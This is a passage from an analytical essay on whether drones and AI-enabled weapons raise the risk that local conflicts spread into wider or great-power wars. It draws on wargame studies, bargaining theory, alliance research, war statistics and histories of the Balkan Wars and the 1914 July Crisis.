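Players may also have responded mildly because the Predator was inexpensive. It cost just over $4 million, against $17 million for the crewed plane in the other games, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the Americans retire their older drones. The survey suggests that price is not the whole explanation, since respondents still favoured milder responses when the aircraft was a Global Hawk, which is far more expensive.

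A more serious limitation is that nobody played Katunia, and the games stopped after measuring the first American response. A show of force kills nobody, but a nervous missile crew could fire at it, and the next aircraft might have people aboard. Escalation depends on what both sides do over several rounds, so a mild first response is encouraging but doesn't show how the crisis would end.

If leaders send drones only where little is at stake, drone incidents will also look harmless for reasons unrelated to the lack of a crew. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies drones over disputed seas and the United States has flown them near Russia. These examples show that some drone missions are sensitive, but not that drone missions are, on average, as sensitive as those for which governments still send pilots. The wargames avoid this selection problem because every team had the same mission, which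 is a good reason to give them weight despite their small size.

### Drones that kill people

Remote-controlled restraint is about how a drone's owner responds to losing it. But if an armed drone kills soldiers in a barracks, the important decision belongs to the soldiers' government. That government feels all the grief and anger that the wargame teams felt over the lost crew, and it makes little difference to them whether anyone was in the aircraft.

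Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues more broadly in *The Remote Revolution* that a drone attack offends the target state's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and so is less likely to provoke an aggressive response. He adds that drones can collect intelligence that helps governments avoid dangerous confrontations. The claim about honour may hold when a drone hits an empty building, like the Sudrian police post, but it is much less convincing when an attack kills people. The shootdown games don't test this claim about honour.

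This limitation has become more important since 2017. Horowitz and Kahn describe the 2026 Iran war as part of an era of "precise mass", in which armies use cheap and increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how Iran used drones and missiles in March 2026 against military bases, energy sites and economic centres in the Gulf states. Wired-Gov's *Clear Warning* (2026) calls the conflict the first major war between states in which both sides used attack drones from the start. Many of these drones destroy themselves when they hit their targets. Their owners expect to lose them, so the question of whether to show restraint after losing one hardly arises.

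The evidence also comes from remotely piloted drones, the Predator and the Global Hawk, rather than from AI weapons, and Lin-Greenberg lists greater autonomy as an unanswered question. But an autonomous drone has no crew to lose either, so its owner should show the same restraint.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make confrontations more frequent. The total risk is the number of incidents times the chance that each one escalates, so drones could raise or lower it.

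The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a tense border where two air forces regularly shoot at each other's aircraft.

| | Incidents a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft only | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Drones replace them, with three times the incidents | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Drones replace them, with six times the incidents | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
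| Drones fly as well as crewed aircraft | 10 crewed, 30 drone | 4% crewed, 1% drone | 0.7 |

In the table, each drone incident is a quarter as dangerous as a crewed one, so total risk falls if there are fewer than four times as many incidents. The border is safer than before with 30 incidents but more dangerous with 60. In the last row, each drone incident is just as mild, but the drones fly alongside crewed aircraft instead of replacing them, so they can only add to the risk. Lin-Greenberg states his thesis for drones that replace crewed aircraft, a condition the last row does not meet.

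The comparison can change again if escalations differ in severity. Suppose an escalation that starts with a dead crew kills 100 people on average and one that starts with a lost drone kills 50. The border with 60 drone incidents then has more escalations than the crewed border but fewer expected deaths, 30 a year against 40. The risk of a great-power war, though, depends less on the average death toll than on the few escalations that keep going.

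Alnajar complains that *The Remote Revolution* doesn't work out whether more frequent but milder clashes add up to more violence or less. Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers allows a rough attempt at an answer. In it, 63% of officers would have raided a rival's chemical weapons plant with drones, but only 31% would have done so with crewed bombers. When an armed drone approached a base, 51% were willing for the United States to shoot it down, compared with 10% for an equally threatening crewed jet.

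At these rates, a government with 100 opportunities to send an aircraft would send 63 drones or 31 bombers, and its rival would shoot down about 32 of the drones or 3 of the bombers. The officers favoured an airstrike 21% of the time after losing a drone and 57% of the time after losing a pilot. The government would therefore launch about seven airstrikes in retaliation for lost drones, or two for lost bombers, even though each drone loss is much less likely to lead to one.

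These totals are not a forecast, because the three answers come from different scenarios and small groups, and American officers answered for both the side that sends the aircraft and the side that shoots. An airstrike on a missile site also falls far short of a regional war. The calculation still helps show which step matters most. If rivals shot at drones only as readily as at bombers, drones would lead to slightly fewer airstrikes, about 1.4 compared with 1.8.

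There is some evidence that states shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. Iran shot down an American drone rather than a crewed P-8 patrol aircraft, and NATO countries have tried to shoot down Russian drones while intercepting Russian jets without firing. Crewed Iranian aircraft rarely entered Pakistan's airspace, but Iranian drones did so several times in 2017, and that June Pakistani jets shot one down. A month earlier, Iran had threatened to strike Pakistani territory after militants based there attacked Iranian security forces, but it made no public comment on the loss of the drone.

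## The case that alliances and interests, not weapons, decide how far a war spreads

Iran may have ignored Pakistan's downing of its drone in 2017 because nobody was aboard, but it might have overlooked a dead pilot too, since Pakistan has nuclear weapons and was not one of Iran's main enemies. People who put politics first prefer the second kind of explanation. They think governments join wars because of treaties, territory, old rivalries and fear that a rival will grow too strong, and that weapons affect how governments fight more than whether they fight.

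The strategist Colin Gray's 1993 book, *Weapons Don't Make War*, argues that policy gives weapons their meaning and not the reverse, according to the synopsis on Blackwell's website. In *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, Gray (2001) traced war to Thucydides' three motives of fear, honour and interest. Machine guns, bombers and the internet did not end war, as people had hoped each would, because war "is not itself a technological problem", he argued. If new weapons can't remove the motives for war, they may not add much to them either.

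Norvia's raid on the police post shows why this argument is appealing. Without Sudria's treaty and Norvia's foreign advisers, the drone attack would have led only to a burnt-out building and a border dispute. If Norvia had used a mortar instead, most of the danger of a wider war would have remained.

### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

Allies can make two opposite mistakes. In chain-ganging, states follow even a reckless ally into war because its defeat would endanger them. In buck-passing, they hold back and hope another state will stop the aggressor. The political theorist Kenneth Waltz thought both mistakes were likely in a world of several roughly equal powers. His examples were the First World War for chain-ganging and the years before the Second for buck-passing.

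A theory that allows states either to join an ally's war at once or to wait can't predict which they will do. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) proposes that the choice depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. Leaders who expect attacks to succeed quickly fear that an ally will collapse before help arrives, so they promise support in advance and join at once. Leaders who expect defenders to hold can wait, since the ally will probably survive and the aggressor will wear itself out.

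Before 1914, French leaders believed that offence was stronger than defence. During a Balkan crisis in 1912, Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did, and the French defence minister complained that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria. By the late 1930s, memories of the trenches had persuaded British and French leaders that defence was stronger. Britain's war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, argued that Britain should announce it would send no army to the continent, so that France would extend its fortifications to the sea at its own expense.

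Both generations were almost exactly wrong about the weapons of their time. The theory therefore depends on what leaders believe about weapons, and AI tools could push those beliefs either way. A government that has watched drones destroy armoured columns in Ukraine might conclude that its ally can hold out if it is given weapons. But *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) describes how Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to destroy long-range bombers, and how Israel launched drones from inside Iran to weaken its air defences. A government that pays more attention to those raids might fear that its ally could lose its air force in one morning, and commit itself sooner.

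Strict chain-ganging also requires allies of similar strength, but Norvia's patron would still be a great power if Norvia lost. Waltz thought superpowers could avoid being dragged into wars by small allies for this reason, although Christensen and Snyder accept that Cold War governments sometimes overreacted anyway. In *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, Richey (2020) expects rivalry between the United States and China to leave American allies in Asia less room to hedge between the two.

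### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Alliances help explain who joins a war, but not why the original parties fail to settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so both would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting.

Suppose Norvia and Sudria dispute a valley worth 100. Norvia would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to Norvia (60 minus 10) and 30 to Sudria (40 minus 10), so both prefer any split that gives Norvia between 50 and 70 to war. Fearon found three things that could stop rational governments from reaching such a deal: private information, a commitment problem or a stake they cannot divide.

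Private information matters because governments have reasons to lie about it. Sudria will say it is ready to fight whether or not it is, so Norvia learns little from the claim. A government may also hide its strengths to stop the enemy from preparing for them. In 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could hardly correct the Russians' view without revealing how it meant to fight.

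AI could make it harder for states to judge each other's strength. Satellites can count tanks but can't show how well a drone's software recognises them, and demonstrating the software would help a rival to defeat it. Yet Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis became less confident of winning because the other side stood firm. They much more often revised their views of the other side's willingness to fight. If hidden willingness to fight matters more than hidden strength, the important unknown in a local war may be whether an outside power will fight for its partner, and AI weapons don't make that much harder to find out.

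Cheaper weapons can also make war more likely without hiding anything. Suppose Norvia thinks a war is equally likely to cost Sudria 5 or 20. Sudria would give up 65 in either case, but would give up 80 only if war would cost it 20. If war would cost Norvia 16, demanding 80 is worth 62 to it on average, so it demands 65, which Sudria is sure to accept. If drones cut Norvia's cost to 4, demanding 80 is worth 68, so Norvia demands 80 and accepts an even chance of war. The valley, the alliances and Sudria's resolve are the same as before. Fearon proved more generally that, under broad conditions, a government unsure of its rival's costs will make a demand that risks war if its own costs are low enough.

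A commitment problem arises when both governments can see a good deal but can't trust each other to keep it. One cause is the advantage of striking first. Suppose again that war costs each side 10, and that Norvia would win 75% of the time if it struck first but only 45% if Sudria did. Norvia then needs at least 65 to stay at peace. Sudria, which would win 55% of the time by striking first, needs at least 45. Together they need 110 from a valley worth 100, so any split leaves at least one of them better off striking first.

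Fearon doubted that real leaders often face a case this extreme, since they have usually lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought first-strike advantages more often leave fewer acceptable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. Drones that can destroy parked aircraft could have this effect, especially if they also reduce the attacker's losses in a war.

Another commitment problem comes from shifts in power. Suppose Sudria would win a war half the time this year but only a fifth of the time from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect about five of the next ten years' income from the valley, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, then even if Norvia hands over the whole valley this year, Sudria can expect only about a fifth of the income for the other nine, which makes less than three years' income in total. Norvia may sincerely promise more, but nobody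 can make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that states might attack before a rival obtains it. Cheap drones and published software should shift power less, because rivals can copy them. But a government that expects rivals to catch up may want to use its lead first.

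Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation of war, since governments can usually trade one issue for another or pay compensation. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems. Fearon thought domestic politics often makes a stake impossible to divide in practice. An AI-fabricated video of an atrocity, for example, might make it politically impossible for a leader to give up any part of a disputed valley.

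### Territory, rivalry and repeated crises

Fearon's model has two states and a single dispute, but most dangerous neighbours have quarrelled for years. In *The Steps to War* (2008), Paul Senese and John Vasquez argued that the danger of war grows over time. It usually starts with a dispute over territory, which people care about deeply and governments find hard to trade away. Each side then looks for allies and builds up its forces. These moves frighten the other side and strengthen hardliners in both countries, so each crisis is harder to settle than the last.

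Their theory challenges the common advice that alliances and military strength keep a country safe. It is hard to test because governments that already expect a war have good reason to find allies and buy weapons, so those steps might result from the danger rather than cause it. The statistics on alliances and the size of wars have the same problem.

Cheap drones could matter here because they make repeated attacks easier. A government that can afford only one air raid a year may be able to afford a drone raid every week, and each raid gives hardliners another grievance. Lin-Greenberg's evidence for restraint comes from single incidents, while Senese and Vasquez were concerned with how a long series of incidents affects politics.

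Gray was much less willing to blame the weapons. According to the summary of his 1993 book, the idea of an "arms race" confuses more than it clarifies. He treated arms as a result of hostility, while Senese and Vasquez, who also put politics first, thought that building arms could make the hostility worse.

### When great-power forces meet

Great powers can fight each other's forces and still avoid a wider war. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American airmen. The American government found out and kept the secret for about half a century, as a review in Lawfare explains. The political scientist Austin Carson calls this tacit collusion, in which two enemies cooperate without any agreement because both fear escalation.

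Secrecy helps limit a war partly because the public can't demand revenge for something it doesn't know about. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that the rival can also read a hidden intervention as a sign that it will stay limited. By keeping quiet, the rival shows that it wants to limit the war too. Carson does not claim to have found a "master cause" of all wartime secrecy, according to Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, and governments also hide things to surprise the enemy or avoid embarrassment.

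The fight near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria on 7 February 2018 was harder to hide. According to The War Horse's *Special Forces Soldiers Reveal First Details of Battle*, about 500 fighters on the Syrian government's side, including Russians from the Wagner mercenary group, attacked 40 American special operations troops and their local allies at a gas plant. PONARS Eurasia notes that the attackers had crossed the Euphrates, breaking a 2015 agreement that separated Russian and American zones. The battle lasted nearly four hours, and American air strikes broke the attack.

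The two governments had a telephone line to prevent accidental clashes. War History Online's *The Battle of Kasham Was a Rare Moment in Post-Cold War History* quotes an American general as saying that the coalition used it well before the attack to remind Russian officials where coalition troops were. American forces reportedly opened fire only after a Russian liaison officer assured them that no regular Russian troops were present, according to Oryx's *Death From Above* (2023). Russia's defence ministry later blamed Syrian militia who had acted without coordinating with it.

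The number of dead is uncertain. Roblin, in *Did U.S. and Russian Troops Fight Their Bloodiest Battle*, gives an American estimate of 100 to 300 casualties and a Syrian government figure of 55 dead, ten of them Russian. Petersohn, in *By fighting wars with private armed forces, Russia risks conflict*, puts the Russian dead at around 100 and notes that there were almost no diplomatic consequences. He attributes this to the use of private contractors, which let both governments deny that their armies had fought each other.

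At least ten Russians died, yet Russia did much less than it had after losing a bomber and its pilot near the Turkish border in 2015. The number of deaths didn't determine the response. Russia could disown the contractors but not a pilot flying one of its military aircraft. It may also have been more cautious because the United States is much stronger than Turkey.

AI tools could help or hinder this kind of restraint. A government can disown an unmarked drone more easily than a mercenary, and can dismiss genuine footage as fake. But two governments can keep a secret only if few others have evidence of it, and software that searches satellite images and social media could expose it. The Americans at Deir ez-Zor also had time to check with a Russian officer, and a weapon programmed to return fire at once would leave no time for that.

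Restraint can also be risky. Carson warned in *Russia and the U.S. just defused a potential crisis in Syria* that leaders who think they can defuse a clash may intervene abroad more readily. He thought Putin probably found it easier to send contractors to Syria because he could disown them if they died. Leaders could find drones easier to send for the same reason.

### Have drones changed war?

Scholars also disagree about how much drones have changed war. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and co-authors, examines the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. It argues that air warfare is still a contest between hiding and finding, and that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming. It found that drones did well when the enemy defended itself badly or when other forces supported the drones, but that they did not generally favour attackers or make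 weak armies equal to strong ones.

Those wars came before the mass use of small drones in Ukraine. Wirtz cites Mark Milley, formerly America's most senior military officer, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who wrote that a simple drone can cost $500 and that ten of them, or $5,000 worth, can disable a $10 million Russian tank. They also attributed two-thirds of Russia's destroyed tanks to drones. At that price, an army can afford to lose many drones to jamming, which weakens an argument based on how easily an enemy can stop each one. Iran's attacks across the Gulf in 2026 showed that a state could also use cheap drones in large numbers against several neighbours.

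This evidence makes it much harder to dismiss drones as a minor improvement but doesn't settle the argument. Wirtz thinks a well-equipped army that combines its forces effectively might still push through a drone defence, and notes that drones in Ukraine work better alongside artillery. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution* accepts that drones have transformed the battlefield there, but calls the change evolutionary.

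Drones could transform how armies fight a local war without giving any other country a reason to join it. Drones helped Iran hit so many of the Gulf states, but it attacked them partly because of their close security ties to the United States.

### Where weapons enter the politics

Weapons can change a government's interests. A government may ignore a civil war 800 kilometres away until one side gets drones that can reach its capital. It then has a reason to take sides, even if its alliances and borders are the same. Gray himself accepted that nuclear weapons had made governments more cautious.

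Weapons can also change how much a government is willing to promise. After the Munich crisis of 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, moved spending from bombers to fighters. According to Christensen and Snyder, he grew more confident that fighters could defeat a German air attack, so he could guarantee Poland's security with less fear of heavy casualties at home. Good defences against drones could likewise make a great power more willing to protect a threatened partner. That might deter an attack or bring the great power into a war it would otherwise have avoided.

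The politics-first view therefore best explains which states are likely to join a war. It explains less well when they join and how much risk they take, because both depend on the losses leaders expect and who they think would win. Leaders misjudged the weapons of 1914 and 1939 even though they could study earlier wars. AI weapons may be even harder to judge, because a software update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks.

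## How often small conflicts have grown into large wars

Local clashes have rarely pulled in outsiders, but the few wars that grew this way account for most of the soldiers killed in wars between states.

Most of the counts come from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to list the world's armed conflicts since 1816. The project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records every case through 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, short of war. Norvia's raid on the police post would qualify, and so would a tank column that drove up to a border and stopped. A companion dataset, *COW War Data, 1816–2007*, lists wars, and includes a war between states only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths.

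Gibler, Miller and Little's *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* recommends removing 373 disputes, or almost 15%, from an earlier version of the dispute data that ran to 2010. This implies a total of about 2,500. Some of the 373 had no identifiable incident behind them, and others were part of another dispute. Liebel's *Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion* (2012) counts 95 wars between states and finds that outsiders joined 26 of them after they had begun.

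| Since 1816 | Number | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Militarised disputes | about 2,500 | 100% |
| Wars between states | 95 | 4% |
| Wars that other states joined later | 26 | 1% |
| Wars in which great powers fought each other | about 10 | 0.4% |

The last row depends on which countries count as great powers. The ten wars usually listed are the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 between France, Austria and Prussia, the Russo-Japanese War, the short Soviet-Japanese border wars of 1938 and 1939, the two world wars, and the Korean War once China entered. At least three of them, the Crimean, First World and Korean wars, started with no more than one great power fighting.

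These percentages are averages over very different events. Many disputes never went beyond threats, so one that starts with a deadly attack is probably more likely than average to become a war. Removing the 373 doubtful disputes only raises the share that became wars from 4% to 4.5%.

Other counts of multi-state wars are higher because they include wars that had three or more participants from the start. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) puts multi-state wars at 40% of all wars from 1823 to 2003.

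Wars that outsiders joined lasted 552 days and killed about 1.08 million soldiers on average, according to Liebel, while wars that outsiders stayed out of lasted 358 days and killed about 59,000. The Second World War accounts for 16.6 million of the battle deaths in the wars that spread. Without it, their average drops to about 455,000, so the average is a poor guide to how deadly the next such war would be.

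### Alliances and borders

Vasquez and Rundlett, in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars* (2016), argue that a war will not grow beyond two states unless some of the states have alliances. They checked whether alliances existed before each war between states from 1816 to 2007. They found them before 91% of 35 wars with three or more participants, and before 58% of 55 two-state wars, according to Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*

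These percentages mean that 32 of the 64 wars preceded by an alliance involved three or more states, compared with only 3 of the 26 wars without one. A prior alliance is nearly necessary for a multi-state war but far from sufficient. Rivalries and shared borders were less common than alliances in multi-state wars. About two thirds of these wars followed a rivalry, and in 60% the participants shared a border.

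The study's data include only wars, so they leave out any attack that an alliance deterred. They therefore can't support the conclusion Peace Science Digest draws from the study, that alliances such as NATO may do more harm than good. The study is better evidence about where a war is likely to spread than about whether the world would be safer without alliances.

Siverson and Starr (1990), in *Opportunity, Willingness, and the Diffusion of War*, studied states that were at peace while others fought between 1816 and 1965. They compared states that had a warring neighbour or ally with those that had neither, using borders and alliances as proxies for the opportunity and willingness to fight.

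In Liebel's summary of their results, bystanders joined in 2.51% of 3,746 cases. For states with some combination of a border and an alliance, the average rose to 6.44%. Small states that both bordered a country at war and had a defence pact with it were the most likely to join, with a chance about twelve times the baseline, or roughly 30%. A major power in the same position had about four times the baseline chance, or 10%.

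Most bystanders stayed out, even when they had an ally or a neighbour at war. The lower figure for major powers is somewhat reassuring about the risk of great-power war, though Liebel finds it puzzling because strong states can intervene more easily. A small state next to a war may have less choice about joining.

Borders and alliances also change slowly, so they can't easily explain why a government that stays out of a war in the first month joins in the tenth. Liebel therefore collected data on individual battles in wars from 1823 to 1988 and found that events during the fighting help to explain late entry. For example, a bystander gains a reason to fight if the front moves closer to it. Long-range drones could have the same effect even if the front doesn't move.

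### When a civil war becomes a quarrel between states

Many local conflicts begin inside one country. In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (2008), Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz tested whether civil wars also lead to disputes between countries. For each year after the Second World War, they recorded whether a militarised dispute began between pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. Disputes began in 4.3% of years when one of the pair had a civil war, and in 2.1% of years when neither did.

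Other differences between the pairs could explain some of that gap. After the researchers controlled for democracy, relative strength, alliances, trade and distance, a civil war still raised the chance of a dispute by 50–80%, depending on which list of civil wars they used. The effect also remained when they compared each pair only with itself over time, so it isn't just that some regions have more of both kinds of violence.

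Disputes between states may coincide with civil wars because neighbours attack a country while it is weak, or because a government in trouble picks a foreign fight to unite its people. To find out why, the researchers examined 431 pairs of states whose disputes coincided with a civil war. In about 40% of them, the dispute came directly out of the civil war. Governments chased rebels across a border or attacked the state that sheltered them, outside states used force to help the rebels, and sometimes stray fire landed in another country.

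The civil wars produced about 150 more disputes than the normal rate would predict. Among the pairs that were in a dispute from its first day, 156 cases came directly out of the civil war, enough to account for the whole excess. Without those cases, the rate fell back to just over 2%. Opportunism and attempts to distract the public may have caused some disputes, but civil wars prevented at least as many by keeping governments busy at home.

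This result matters for cheap drones because they make it easier to raid rebel camps abroad. It is about disputes, though, and most disputes stay small. If these disputes become wars at the usual rate of about 4%, a pair of states would have one extra war between them for roughly every 1,200 years of civil war. But with 30 civil wars at once and five neighbours for each, there would be 150 such pairs and an extra war about every eight years.

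### Why nobody can tell how deadly a war will be

In the mid-twentieth century, the British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars follow a power law. This means that wars have no typical size, and that very large wars are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. To illustrate power laws, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset notes that if Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

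Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested Richardson's idea on 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, using an analysis he had first published in 2018. The power law fits the 51 largest, those with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The chance that one of these wars ends with at least *x* deaths is:

*Pr(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^−(a−1)*

Here *m* is the size at which the power law starts, 7,061 deaths, and *a* sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Clauset estimates that *a* is 1.53.

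If a war has already killed 10,000 soldiers, the chance that its death toll will reach one million is the probability of reaching a million divided by the probability of reaching 10,000. The *m* cancels out, which leaves (1,000,000/10,000)^−0.53, or 100^−0.53. That is 0.087, so about one such war in eleven reaches a million.

The estimate of *a* has a margin of error of ±0.07, which puts the chance between about 6% and 12%. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports that several researchers, including the political scientist Bear Braumoeller in 2019, found values of *a* between about 1.5 and 1.7, depending on the wars and years they included. If *a* is 1.7, the chance is 4%.

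Even 4% is far higher than a more ordinary distribution would give. If war deaths followed an exponential curve with an average of 50,000 (an invented figure), a war that had reached 10,000 deaths would have about one chance in 400 million of passing a million. Under the power law, a war has about a 30% chance of growing tenfold whether it has killed 10,000 people or 100,000, so leaders have little reason to take comfort in a war still being small.

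The formula describes only the number of deaths in a war, not the number of countries involved, and two large states could kill a million of each other's soldiers without any other country joining. It also covers only wars between states, and civil wars behave differently.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars become large. The largest wars usually grew because the fighting got worse along the way, not because they started with intense fighting or lasted unusually long. Each year a war continued, it had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling its yearly deaths and a 1% chance of multiplying them by ten or more. Falls of the same size were just as likely, except that very large civil wars tended to calm down, while wars between states showed no such tendency.

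Clauset and colleagues suggest that foreign support might remove this brake from a civil war. They mention American aid to the Afghan rebels in the 1980s and outside help in the Greek civil war of the 1940s. If they are right, a civil war becomes more likely to grow very deadly around the time other states get involved. But they didn't test this idea, and their evidence on wars between states comes from only 97 yearly changes in 18 wars.

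Neither study looked at weapons, and the statistics would miss quite a large effect from them. So Richardson's pattern gives only weak support to Gray's view that technology matters less than people think, even though it covers wars fought with muskets and wars fought with jets. Clauset counted "large" wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Although the rate had halved, 62% of Clauset's simulations of a world with constant risk contained a stretch at least as quiet as the later period. The quiet would have to last about another hundred years to be good evidence of a real change.

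If AI weapons made large wars twice as common, it could take several decades of additional wars to detect the change in data like these. The power law is a reason to take small wars seriously, whatever weapons the parties use, but it does not show whether AI makes them more likely to grow.

### The recent rise

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses a much lower threshold than the Correlates of War Project. It counts fighting as a conflict if it involves at least one government and kills at least 25 people in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars by UCDP's definition, meaning they killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year.

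Conflicts between states went from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, also a record. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists the eight:

- Russia and Ukraine
- Israel and Iran
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis
- India and Pakistan
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia

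The other 57 conflicts were within states. UCDP calls such a conflict internationalised if a foreign government sends troops to fight in it. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which analyses UCDP's data, warned in 2026 of "more internationalized conflicts" as well as more wars.

Gleditsch and colleagues found that civil wars turned into international disputes in large part because other governments took sides. More foreign troops in civil wars should therefore mean more chances for states to clash, but how much the risk rises depends on whom the troops support. If every foreign contingent is helping the government, no two foreign armies are fighting each other, whereas if two rival powers have sent forces to opposite sides, a single night of fighting could kill soldiers from both. A total that combines these situations can rise without much change in the danger of a wider war, or stay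 level while the danger grows.

Four of the eight conflicts between states are also related, since they involve Israel or the Houthis and are connected to the war in Gaza. According to DW, Israel was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran and against the Houthis in the same period. Much of the recent rise therefore comes from a single local war that spread across its region. The claim about AI weapons predicts that local wars will spread in this way and then grow into wars between great powers, but no two great powers fought each other in any of the eight conflicts. Drones were used in several of them, but a count of conflicts can't show whether any would have stayed smaller without drones.

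### Too few great-power wars

Of the ten great-power wars in the past two centuries, nine began before the end of 1945 and only one since. The risk has probably fallen, but ten wars is too small a sample to prove it. If ten wars fell at random across the years from 1816 to 2026, the chance that no more than one would fall after 1945 is about 6%. The chance is 12% if we exclude the two Soviet-Japanese border wars, which some people would hardly call great-power wars.

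Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason the risk of large wars might have fallen. But they arrived at about the same time as the United Nations and America's permanent alliances, so the dates can't show how much each contributed. If nuclear weapons make great powers more careful, estimates based on older wars overstate how likely the next one is and badly understate how many people it could kill. Clauset's model puts the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century. That figure assumes the risk has been constant since 1823, so I wouldn't rely on it for a world with nuclear weapons.

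The record also contains almost no direct evidence about AI. The dispute data end in 2014 and the list of wars ends in 2007, before armies used cheap drones in large numbers or let software help choose their targets. The UCDP figures run to 2025, but they cover only a few years with the new weapons, and most of those years include the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

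## How past wars drew in outside powers, step by step

Statistics on past wars can't show why one crisis spreads while a very similar one doesn't. The cases below show in more detail how outsiders decided whether to join. Historians know these cases well because the wars spread or nearly did, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often local wars spread.

### The Balkan Wars, 1912–1913

In October 1912, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire to take most of its remaining land in Europe. According to Hall's *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (2014), Russian diplomats had helped bring the four together as a barrier to Austria-Hungary's ambitions in the region. The Ottoman armies collapsed within weeks, and no great power tried to save them.

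Serbia was winning, and its troops were marching to the Adriatic, where Austria-Hungary's leaders would not let it have a port. If Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, Russia might defend Serbia. Germany would then support Austria-Hungary, and France would support Russia. The French ambassador in London described almost exactly this sequence to the British foreign secretary and asked what Britain would do.

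Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014) disagree in *Beginning the Great War* about how close Europe came to war in late 1912. John Röhl, one of the four scholars, thinks it came very close. On 19 November, Germany's foreign secretary told Vienna that it could count on German support in a war with Russia. On 3 December, a British minister warned the German ambassador that Britain would probably not stay out of a European war that began with an invasion of Serbia. Five days later the Kaiser and his commanders backed away, and on 11 December Austria-Hungary decided not to attack. Thomas Otte is more sceptical, pointing out that the German government had no coordinated policy and did not prepare systematically for war afterwards.

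Meanwhile, the great powers' ambassadors met in London and agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia away from the sea. When Montenegro captured the Albanian town of Scutari anyway, the powers sent warships, and the Montenegrins left within two weeks.

The victors then quarreled over Macedonia. Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece at the end of June 1913, and while its army was fighting them, Romania and the Ottoman Empire invaded Bulgaria to gain land rather than to rescue an ally. Russia had been Bulgaria's patron but let it lose. By Hall's figures, the armies lost nearly 240,000 men in the two wars, yet no two great powers fought each other.

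### From Sarajevo to Britain's entry, 1914

A year later, a crisis over the same small country led to a world war in 37 days. *July Crisis 1914*, from 1914-1918-online, and the MIT course handout *The Origins of World War I* describe most of this sequence.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb shoots Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
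| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary unconditional support, the "blank cheque" |
| 7 July | Most ministers in Vienna agree to provoke a war with demands that Serbia will have to refuse |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum and 48 hours to answer |
| 25 July | Russia orders early war preparations; Serbia accepts most of the demands; Austria-Hungary orders mobilisation against Serbia |
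| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation; a British warning reaches Berlin in the evening |
| 30 July | Russia orders full mobilisation |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

In 1914, almost four weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. Austro-Hungarian soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and ministers wanted to wait until the French president had left a meeting with the Tsar in St Petersburg.

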